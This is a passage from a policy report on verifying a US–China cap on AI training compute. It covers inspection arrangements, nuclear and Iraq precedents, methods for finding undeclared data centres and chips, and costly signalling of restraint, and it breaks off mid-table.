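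The inspectors may pass on only what is pertinent, but the agreement's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Anything an inspector tells the technical body will therefore reach the rival's intelligence service, so information that isn't pertinent has to be filtered out before the team leaves the building.

### Who comes in, and what the host may cover

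If both sides have to approve each inspector after the call, the 24 hours can run out while they argue over names. MIRI's draft therefore provides for lists of approved inspectors, which the parties would keep up to date. States could still abuse a veto. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. Giving each state a fixed number of rejections could limit this. For example, neutral states could nominate 60 people, each rival could strike off ten, and a draw on the day could pick eight of the remaining 40.

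Each rival might trust some nationalities more than others, so a mixed team could include people from states close to each side. Baker and colleagues suggest an intermediate arrangement, in which the Verifier state runs its own inspection office but hires citizens of third countries to interview staff. This would be quicker to set up than a new international body, although the Prover state would probably regard the interviewers as its rival's employees.

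The notice period has to be long enough for the host to cover its secrets but too short for it to hide a breach. The IAEA's basic agreements allow 24 hours' notice for many visits. A stricter protocol, which many states have added since the 1990s, cuts this to two hours for some visits. Two hours would probably be enough for a data centre to cover its secrets if it had rehearsed the procedure.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, the host may in that time remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In the example data centre, staff would switch off the screens and cover labels that name projects, but leave serial numbers, cables and seals in view. They could not conceal the size of the cooling plant or where the power comes in, both of which would be useful to a saboteur.

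Inspecting by video could spare the host a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes remote inspections to confirm where exported American chips are, but warns that a cheater could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Adding physical sensors would help, because the cheater would have to fool several independent systems at the same time. For a secret site, though, a video feed may be worse than a visitor, because whoever receives it can record everything and study it later.

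A host can also obstruct an inspection without refusing anything. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is about audits of AI companies, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide a credible and complete set in time, which delayed later audits. The paper also cites a European rule that lets a company object to a data request and propose another way to answer the question. An inspection agreement could go further and require a host that keeps inspectors out of a room to offer evidence of equal value, such as a power reading for that room.

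The report on the example cluster could be a single page listing how many chips the team counted, which sampled chips were present, which seals were intact, and where the host refused access. Each inspector would sign separately and could add a dissent. The host could ask the team to delete a classified detail before leaving, as long as the report marked the deletion. Both states would receive the same page.

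### Nuclear measurements that hide what they measure

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two traditions of nuclear verification that AI researchers often treat as one: IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, and arms control treaties that let rival states check each other. Neutral inspectors have therefore worked mostly in civilian plants, while the superpowers sent their own people to each other's missile sites. There is very little precedent for a neutral team working inside a great power's classified facility.

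Narrowing what inspectors measure can make an agreement possible, as it did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes two rounds of talks. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to one production site, with a sensor at the exit that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both sides understood that this system might miss some violations, but they judged the risk acceptable.

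The treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the factory gate for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory. At missile bases, they could tell the SS-20 from the SS-25 without seeing a warhead by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the neutron patterns were different.

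Neutral inspectors came closest to classified weapons material in the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. The two countries had declared some of their plutonium surplus to military needs and wanted the agency to confirm that it never returned to weapons. Some of it was still in weapon parts whose shape and composition were secret, so engineers developed an information barrier that showed the inspector only a green or red light. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a shielded enclosure compared the readings with agreed thresholds to check, for instance, whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether there was more than a set amount.

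Prototypes worked in demonstrations, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. The initiative ended in 2002, and neither country ever put classified material under the system. This fits Panda and McKeon's general view that technical limits have constrained nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political.

Britain and Norway tested whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. In 2010 the teams practised managed access in Britain. They also jointly built an information barrier whose design both sides could study. They did not fully solve the problem of custody. The host won't let a device near a warhead until it has checked the device alone, and after that the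 inspector can't be certain that the device is still the same one. Random selection reduces this doubt but can't remove it.

The secure evaluation room for sealed logs is also an information barrier, and it has the same custody problem with far more complicated equipment. Its evaluations also rely on records that the Prover state supplied, which is a disadvantage compared with the nuclear version. A neutron detector measures the plutonium itself, which emits neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates.

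### Exempting a known amount

The standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons lets them withdraw nuclear material from IAEA checks while they use it for a military purpose other than weapons, chiefly as fuel for submarine reactors. The state must agree on arrangements with the agency and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the state doesn't have to reveal how the reactor works. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

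For about half a century, no state used this exemption. Brazil opened talks with the agency about it in 2022 and Australia in 2023, because both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines. Critics have long worried about the exemption because the fuel in one submarine can be enough for several bombs, and inspectors can't check it for years.

A similar rule for AI would exempt a fixed number of military chips from all inspection, but the number would have to be small. Even at full rated speed, about 630 of the example's chips would take five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, half as many chips would take the same time. An exemption of that size would suit a military that wants to run a finished model in secret, but would be of little use for training a large one. The 20,000-chip cluster would still need some form of inspection.

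### Iraq and the inspectors who were also spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the disarmament with the IAEA. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and went on paying them. Formally, UNSCOM was an international body, as a third-state inspectorate would be.

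The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. The truth came out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996, according to the post-war American investigation that Coe and Vaynman cite, Iraq had suspended its programmes and had no banned weapons left, though it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

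Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam by supporting uprisings and coup plots, and the inspections became part of that effort. The CIA penetrated UNSCOM's teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. This was possible because the places inspectors most needed to see also held secrets about Saddam's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and organising his bodyguard, so anyone who interviewed its officers about weapons might also learn how to kill him.

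Coe and Vaynman, citing a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved such sites. In captured recordings of meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for refusing to comply, and UN inspectors did not return until late 2002.

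Each side's conclusion made sense from its own position. Iraq's leaders concluded that full access would help their enemies remove them, whether or not they had banned weapons. Senior American officials concluded that a government with nothing to hide would have given inspectors full access. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be protecting itself, but the official view did not change. The American judgement in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at concealment, the lack of direct evidence did not reassure anyone. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

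Coe and Vaynman reject other scholars' argument that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. They point out that the American investigators who searched the country after the invasion satisfied themselves that it had none, even during an insurgency. In their view, inspectors could in principle have been given enough access, but Saddam could not have survived granting it. Their account may understate how much damage Iraq's early lies did. After four years of proven concealment, obstruction would have looked like guilt even if the CIA had stayed away.

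Even an honest Prover state might refuse to let inspectors into the hall where the power lines enter its data centre, because a saboteur could use what the inspectors see. The Verifier state couldn't tell this refusal from an attempt to hide a second cluster. The two states could make such confusion less likely by agreeing in advance which rooms are closed, why, and what evidence the Prover state will provide instead. The Verifier state would then treat a refusal as a warning only if the room was not on the agreed list.

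### Which states could do it

The work requires two kinds of expertise. Many countries have technicians who can count servers and check seals, but far fewer have experts who could spot a modified chip. Most of those experts work in places that depend on the United States for their security. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korean companies dominate the special memory they need. China would have little reason to regard inspectors from these places as neutral. Switzerland and Singapore have good engineers and might be acceptable to both sides, but neither makes leading AI chips. A practical solution may be to have neutral inspectors do the counting and sampling, and to send any suspicious chip to two laboratories, one trusted by each side.

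Foreign intelligence services can infiltrate neutral states too. For decades, governments around the world bought encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened its products. An inspectorate with regular access to the secret data centres of great powers would be an even more attractive target for intelligence services.

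A larger inspection team is more likely to leak. Suppose a hostile service has a 5% chance of recruiting any given inspector. A team of eight then has a 34% chance of including at least one spy, and one is enough to leak what the team saw. But a larger team also produces a more reliable report, because if every inspector signs separately, the Prover state would have to corrupt all of them to suppress a dissent. It would help to split the work, sending two inspectors into the server rooms at a time and drawing the pairs by lot.

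*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that an oversight body or a trusted contractor vet the inspectors' own security, and that inspectors work in controlled rooms where they can't copy or keep data. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer human auditors, though a military secret may stay valuable for longer than anyone would agree to be isolated. They also consider AI auditors, which could analyse records and whose memory an operator can wipe after each job. The two states would have to agree on whose model to use and how to make sure that nobody had tampered with it.

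Even if the inspectors were honest and nobody had recruited them, the Verifier state would have to trust a report on a building that its own people had never entered. Coe and Vaynman write that a third party may be too partial to report the cheating it finds, or that the other side may have infiltrated it. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China would each insist on doing their own analysis, so their draft gives both countries all the raw information. The IAEA depends on national intelligence services for many of its leads. It investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and Baker found that tips from these services were the main or only reason it began investigating in three of them.

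The Verifier state could at least test the inspectors' skill by having its engineers hide chips in a mock data centre for teams to find. If teams found the chips in all 20 trials, the Verifier state could be 95% confident that they would succeed at least 86% of the time under similar conditions. But such a test can't show how the inspectors would behave after a bribe or a threat.

The state relying on the inspectors would give most weight to evidence it can examine itself, such as a signed answer from a chip it picked or a photograph of a seal it made. It would have to take the inspectors' word for the rest, including how many servers there are and that there isn't another server room behind the wall.

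## Showing that there is no second, undeclared run

Even if every check on the example cluster succeeds, the Prover state could have trained a larger model in a building it never declared. None of the evidence comes from that building, so all of it would look the same whether or not that training happened.

A state can prove that a run took place by showing its records, but it can rule out a second run only by accounting for every place that could have held one. Random sampling works well on the declared cluster's logs, where 25 draws are enough to detect a breach because it would falsify so many entries. Sampling hardly helps to find an undeclared site, which may be a single building. If 5,000 buildings in the country could hold the site, 25 random visits would find it only 0.5% of the time. The Verifier state therefore needs evidence that points to a particular building or shows that chips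 are missing.

### How many chips a hidden run needs

About 7,900 of the example's chips could reach the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Fewer chips could reach it over a longer period, because the cap doesn't reset each year. A cheat could also copy the declared model to the hidden site and train it further there. The declared run left only 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unused, so about 2,500 chips could reach the cap in a year.

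For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI to put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips, and they attribute 1.12 million of those to China. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' performance. The chip in the example is equivalent to roughly one H100.

| Hidden run | Chips needed | Share of a stock of 1.12 million |
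|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 2.6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, or in one year with 8-bit numbers | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, added to the declared model | 2,500 | 0.2% |

To rule out a year-long hidden run up to the cap, the Verifier state would have to account for more than 99% of such a stock.

### The first catalogue of methods

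*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres. Five need little or no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper calls all five national technical means, although in arms control the term usually covers only satellites, interception and other remote collection. Three others are inspections, and the last two rely on chips that report their own location or use.

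The table combines that list with later work. The scales for satellites and power records come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the others are judgements.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Smallest scale | Prover state's help | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, customs and sales records | Chips missing from the declaration | Any, if the records are complete | Needed if it makes its own chips | Smuggling, or older chips |
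| Financial records | Large purchases of equipment | A big order | Needed for its own banks | Shell companies |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling, waste heat | About 10 megawatts | None | An underground hall |
| Electricity records | A large, constant load | About 10 megawatts | Needed, unless spies get the data | A site inside a power plant |
| Staff movements | Specialists who drop out of public work | A few dozen people | None | Staff with no public record |
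| Interviews | Accounts that don't fit together | Any | Needed | Coached staff |
| Whistleblowers | The site itself | Any | None, though legal protection helps | A small, loyal team |
| Interception | Orders, messages, plans | Any | None | Couriers and isolated networks |

### Counting chips instead of hunting for buildings

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips. Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites, so finding the large buildings may not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because one would be too large and complex. If the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins.

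The Verifier state can then draw up a balance. It adds the chips that the Prover state has made and bought, subtracts those it has exported or scrapped, and compares the result with what inspectors have counted. With invented figures for a stock the size of China's:

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made at home | 620,000 |
| Imported | + 540,000 |
| Exported | − 10,000 |
| Scrapped | − 30,000 |
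| Should exist | 1,120,000 |
| Counted at declared sites | 1,112,000 |
| Missing | 8,000 |

The missing 8,000 chips would be enough for the hidden run. But a 5% error in the figure for home production would be 31,000 chips, nearly four times as many. To notice the gap, the Verifier state would have to know home production to within about 1.3%, even if every other figure were exact. A state could also report 8,000 working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would have to see the remains.

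A balance can be exact for new chips, because the parties can track each one by its serial number. Older chips are harder to account for. Customs records show legal imports, and Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for surges in imports that a region's declared data centres can't explain. As a precedent, they cite Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. Neither customs records nor such checks would cover smuggled chips. A state that makes its own chips also keeps its own production records, so it could falsify them.

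Estimates differ on how many existing chips the parties could find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for worldwide. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Together, a million chips could complete 126 runs at the cap every year, though no single state is likely to own them all.

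The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But missing 1.5% of a stock of 1.12 million would leave 16,800 chips untracked, enough for two runs at the cap in a year.

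In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states can declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This argument depends on how much computing the open projects are allowed to do. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a participant explains that the plan deliberately lets open computing grow so that covert projects fall behind. If the open projects have to stop at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, 16,800 hidden chips could overtake them within a year.

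### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a large data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres.

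Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these features become less noticeable as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

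The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single public analysis, which used a program to classify satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that size. An intelligence agency may do better, but nobody had tried to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

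The example's 7,900 chips would use about 8 megawatts, so the hidden run falls just below the limit even before the Prover state hides anything.

Thermal images can help assess a building that already looks suspicious. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them as a way to see when a data centre goes live. A supposed warehouse that gives off heat all night would deserve a closer look, though many ordinary factories also run hot overnight.

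Public trackers show how much outsiders can find when owners aren't hiding their sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then checks them against images and building permits. A secret military site would produce few of these leads. Epoch AI also says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and the site in the example is less than a tenth of that size.

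### What outsiders worked out about Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI without access to the site:

1. They bought detailed satellite images, which showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out.
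2. They counted the cooling units on four finished buildings in the other zones. From the type, size and number of units, they estimated that these buildings could support up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of activity. One image showed vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghosts around them, which meant that they were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
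4. They scaled the power down, because only about 76% of the server racks in the area are reportedly in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts for the three running buildings.
5. They inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked this against Huawei's total sales. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the newer chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold 11% of them, which is plausible.

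Several of these steps could go wrong. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. The analyst also has to recognise the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook a different kind of cooler at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

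The interval for Horinger is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, about 13 times the 7,900 chips in the hidden run. A count this rough is good enough to compare China's largest sites with America's, but not to show whether that many chips are missing from a national balance.

Horinger was also easy to find. Builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony in October 2023, and the first building began operating about 20 months later. Local officials also announced when another building was complete. If a state built a secret site this large from scratch, analysts would have more than a year to spot it in satellite images before any training began. Commercial satellite images have exposed military construction before. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private organisations, rather than Beijing or Washington,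 decided when to disclose what they had found.

An image also can't show who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis estimated that government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI need 45,000 H100-equivalents, and ranked these uses among the hardest to estimate. That is more than five times what the hidden run needs, so an error of a fifth would be enough to hide the run.

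### Electricity and unusual hiding places

AI chips use about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst could pick out the constant loads from a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but the same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Factories, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

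A Prover state could hand over its electric utility's records of every large customer and let the Verifier state choose some of them to visit. But a military base with its own generators would not appear in those records.

A state could also hide a data centre on the seabed, where the water would cool it and satellites couldn't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, using 150 to 200 megawatts. Even at that size, a current of about 0.17 metres per second would carry the heat away fast enough to hide it among natural changes in temperature. A listening device could pick up the hum of the electrical transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but it would usually have to be inside the Prover state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same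 frequencies.

Construction and repairs are much easier to see. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables such a site needs. Training also requires frequent maintenance. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers can't easily replug a cable 35 metres under the sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place.

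Their analysis is less reassuring for a small run. The 7,900 chips would fit into about six underwater capsules of the size they assume, instead of 75 to 100. Repairs would still be a problem, but the builders would need far fewer deliveries and much less time at sea.

### People who know about the site

Someone who works at a hidden site can reveal it, however small the site is. Iraq's hidden weapons work came to light through a defector in 1995, after years of inspections. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every claim in the agreement. States could set up the first two quickly because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

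Whether anyone reports an undeclared site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each insider independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 64% with 50 insiders and 26% with 15. A military would choose people much less likely to report it than that, and would keep the team small.

Rewards and protection could make staff more likely to report an undeclared run. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Someone who exposes a secret military programme would need resettlement abroad as well as money. Baker and colleagues suggest a confidential channel with a narrow scope, so that staff can report a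 breach without publishing other secrets. The Prover state could show good faith by making such reports legal, but staff would have to believe that they wouldn't be punished for making them.

Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews because a state may stop its employees from contacting anyone. Interviewers could separately ask engineers on the declared project where former colleagues went and what equipment left the building, then compare the answers. Someone who knows nothing about a hidden site may still mention a transfer that makes no sense. The Prover state can coach its staff. It can also leave accomplices off the interview list, so the Verifier state should choose whom to question. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

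The Verifier state can also watch for specialists who disappear from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The signal would be weaker for AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret and a military can train its own engineers.

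Interception and spying require no consent and have no fixed lower limit on the size of run they can detect. Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find it hard to check the findings. A site that sends nothing over public networks leaves little to intercept, but someone still has to order the chips, arrange the power and tell commanders what the model can do.

Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each miss half of all hidden sites would together miss one in eight. But hiding chips in a tunnel under a military base defeats satellites, thermal cameras and the utility's records all at once. The tunnel would not affect insiders' reports or the count of missing chips, so these add the most to satellite evidence.

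### Old bases, old chips and smaller runs

A state that uses a building it already has avoids the long construction period that made Horinger visible. Many bases have guards, spare power and halls that no outsider has entered. Another 8 megawatts of cooling at a naval shipyard might attract no attention. The Prover state could invite inspectors to a sample of such places, under rules that let it cover its equipment, but these are the places where it has the most legitimate secrets.

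Chips that a state bought before the agreement are the largest gap in the balance. A government that expects a cap has a strong reason to stockpile. At $30,000 each, 7,900 chips cost $237 million, which a large defence budget could cover, and the state could split the order among shell companies. The later the parties start to record serial numbers, the more chips will already be in use without a reliable record. A state that wants to be believed later could therefore start its own register and hand over the hashes now, even before it agrees to any limit.

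Splitting a secret run across several sites makes it harder to detect by satellite. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of around 5,000 chips could carry out one large run together. If a run used eight sites with 1,000 chips each, every site would use about a megawatt and look like any mid-sized commercial building from above. But splitting the run also slows training, means more staff know the secret and could reveal it, and creates traffic between the sites that a rival might intercept.

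Better algorithms help the cheat without any such drawback. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, about 1,000 chips would be enough after three years. Those chips would cost around $30 million, use one megawatt and make up less than 0.1% of a stock of 1.12 million. The stock will probably have grown by then, so the Verifier state would have to find fewer chips in a larger total.

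## Signalling restraint by accepting costs

Checks at the declared site can't rule out a hidden cluster, and a search of the country would probably miss a small one. The Prover state can still try to make its promise believable by sending a costly signal, which means accepting a burden that would hurt it much more if it were planning to cheat.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending something upfront that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that would be damaging to break, usually because voters would punish the leader for breaking it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, though at a higher risk of war.

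*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the state can recover them by keeping its word, as with a deposit. Quek described a threat of war to 1,707 American adults and varied its cost on a scale from 0 to 10. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible than a costless one at 10, but not at 2. Only reducible costs made it more credible at 2. The participants were judging a threat, so the result may not apply to a promise of restraint.

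Promises may be harder to make credible than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a leader who publicly threatens war and means it loses nothing by making the threat public, because they never face the punishment for backing down. But home audiences seldom punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Experiments have found this punishment to be weaker than the punishment for backing down from a threat, or absent. Gestures of restraint also tend to harm honest states. For example, a country that cuts its forces to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others.

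### Reassurance between states that distrust each other

Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that two states that would both rather cooperate can discover this about each other if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a laboratory game for money. Each player is either benign or hostile and doesn't know which the partner is. The pair plays two rounds, and the second pays as follows:

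| Outcome | A benign player earns | A hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player defects, the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The player cooperates, the partner defects | $0 | $0 |

The opening round pays the same amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2, so the experimenters could vary how much the early gesture cost.

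Suppose one partner in three is benign and only benign players cooperate in the first round. Cooperating in that round then earns the trust of any benign partner, which is worth an average of 22 cents in the second round to benign and hostile players alike. With a factor of 1, cooperating costs a benign player 11 cents and a hostile player 33 cents, so only benign players gain by it. If the factor drops to 0.5, the hostile player's cost falls to 17 cents, so hostile players gain by cooperating too. Above 2, cooperating costs even a benign player more than 22 cents, so nobody does it.

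The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, behaved roughly as the model predicts but less consistently. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when trust started low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Under Kydd's theory, a well-chosen signal should work however distrustful the players are, so this result is discouraging for rivals that start out expecting the worst.

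### What makes a signal informative

The same condition applies to a state with a secret training run. A signal separates honest states from cheats if

cost to an honest state < value of being believed < cost to a cheat.

An honest state will accept a burden only if it gains more from being believed than it loses from the burden. If the same is true of a cheating state, it will accept the burden too, and the Verifier state will learn nothing from its acceptance.

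A state that plans to cheat may also gain more from being believed than an honest state would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. A state that secretly plans to do so has more to gain from being left alone than an honest one, so it would accept any sunk cost that an honest state would accept. In the paper's model, neither sunk nor instalment costs can distinguish the two. A state would gain much less from breaching a compute cap, but the objection still applies. If the Prover state conspicuously spent a billion dollars, it would show that it had the money, but not that it was complying with the cap. A better signal would remove the state's means of cheating, or impose a cost only if it cheats.

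### Cutting the cluster to 8,000 chips

Suppose the Prover state has finished its 100-day run, and its forces need 5,000 chips for inference. It then removes 12,000 of its 20,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 8,000 can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so training a new model up to the cap would take all of them the full year. An honest state gives up chips it had no urgent use for, while a cheating state that keeps up the inference loses 80% of its spare chips, going from 15,000 to 3,000.

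The state could still breach the cap after the cut, because the declared model has already used 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 3,000 spare chips could push that model past the cap in about 300 days, compared with 60 days for the 15,000 spare chips before the cut. If the state stopped all inference, the whole cluster would take 112 days, compared with 45 before the cut. The cut gives the Verifier state longer to discover false logs, as long as someone keeps metering the remaining chips.

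Suppose, using invented figures, that being believed is worth $1 billion to both an honest state and a cheat, because the rival then postpones a matching cluster. The cut costs each of them $200 million in resale losses and lost reserves. The cheat also loses the forbidden model, which it values at $2 billion. The honest state would therefore gain $800 million from the cut, and the cheat would lose $1.2 billion.

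But the cheat's loss depends on how well the remaining chips can run:

| How the 8,000 chips run | FLOP in a year | Days to train a new model up to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 362 |
| 60% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 241 |
| 40% utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 181 |
| 60% utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 121 |

If a state's engineers can achieve what the last row describes, the state would have more capacity after the cut than the 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year that the rival thought it had before. To keep a year's capacity at the cap in that case, the state would have to cut down to about 2,600 chips. Even an honest state would refuse, because its forces need 5,000.

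A hidden site defeats the signal because a cheating state can make the same cut as an honest one, and look just as restrained, while training the forbidden model elsewhere. It doesn't lose the $2 billion. It pays $200 million for the cut and $237 million for 7,900 hidden chips. Even if the building and its running costs double the price of the site, the total is about $670 million, which is less than being believed is worth.

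The removed chips could equip the hidden site. Just 2,500 of the 12,000 would push the declared model past the cap within a year. To prevent this, the Prover state would have to sell the removed chips to buyers the rival can check, or destroy them in front of inspectors.

### Other burdens a state could accept

| Burden | Cost to an honest state | What a cheat would lose | How a cheat could escape |
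|---|---|---|---|
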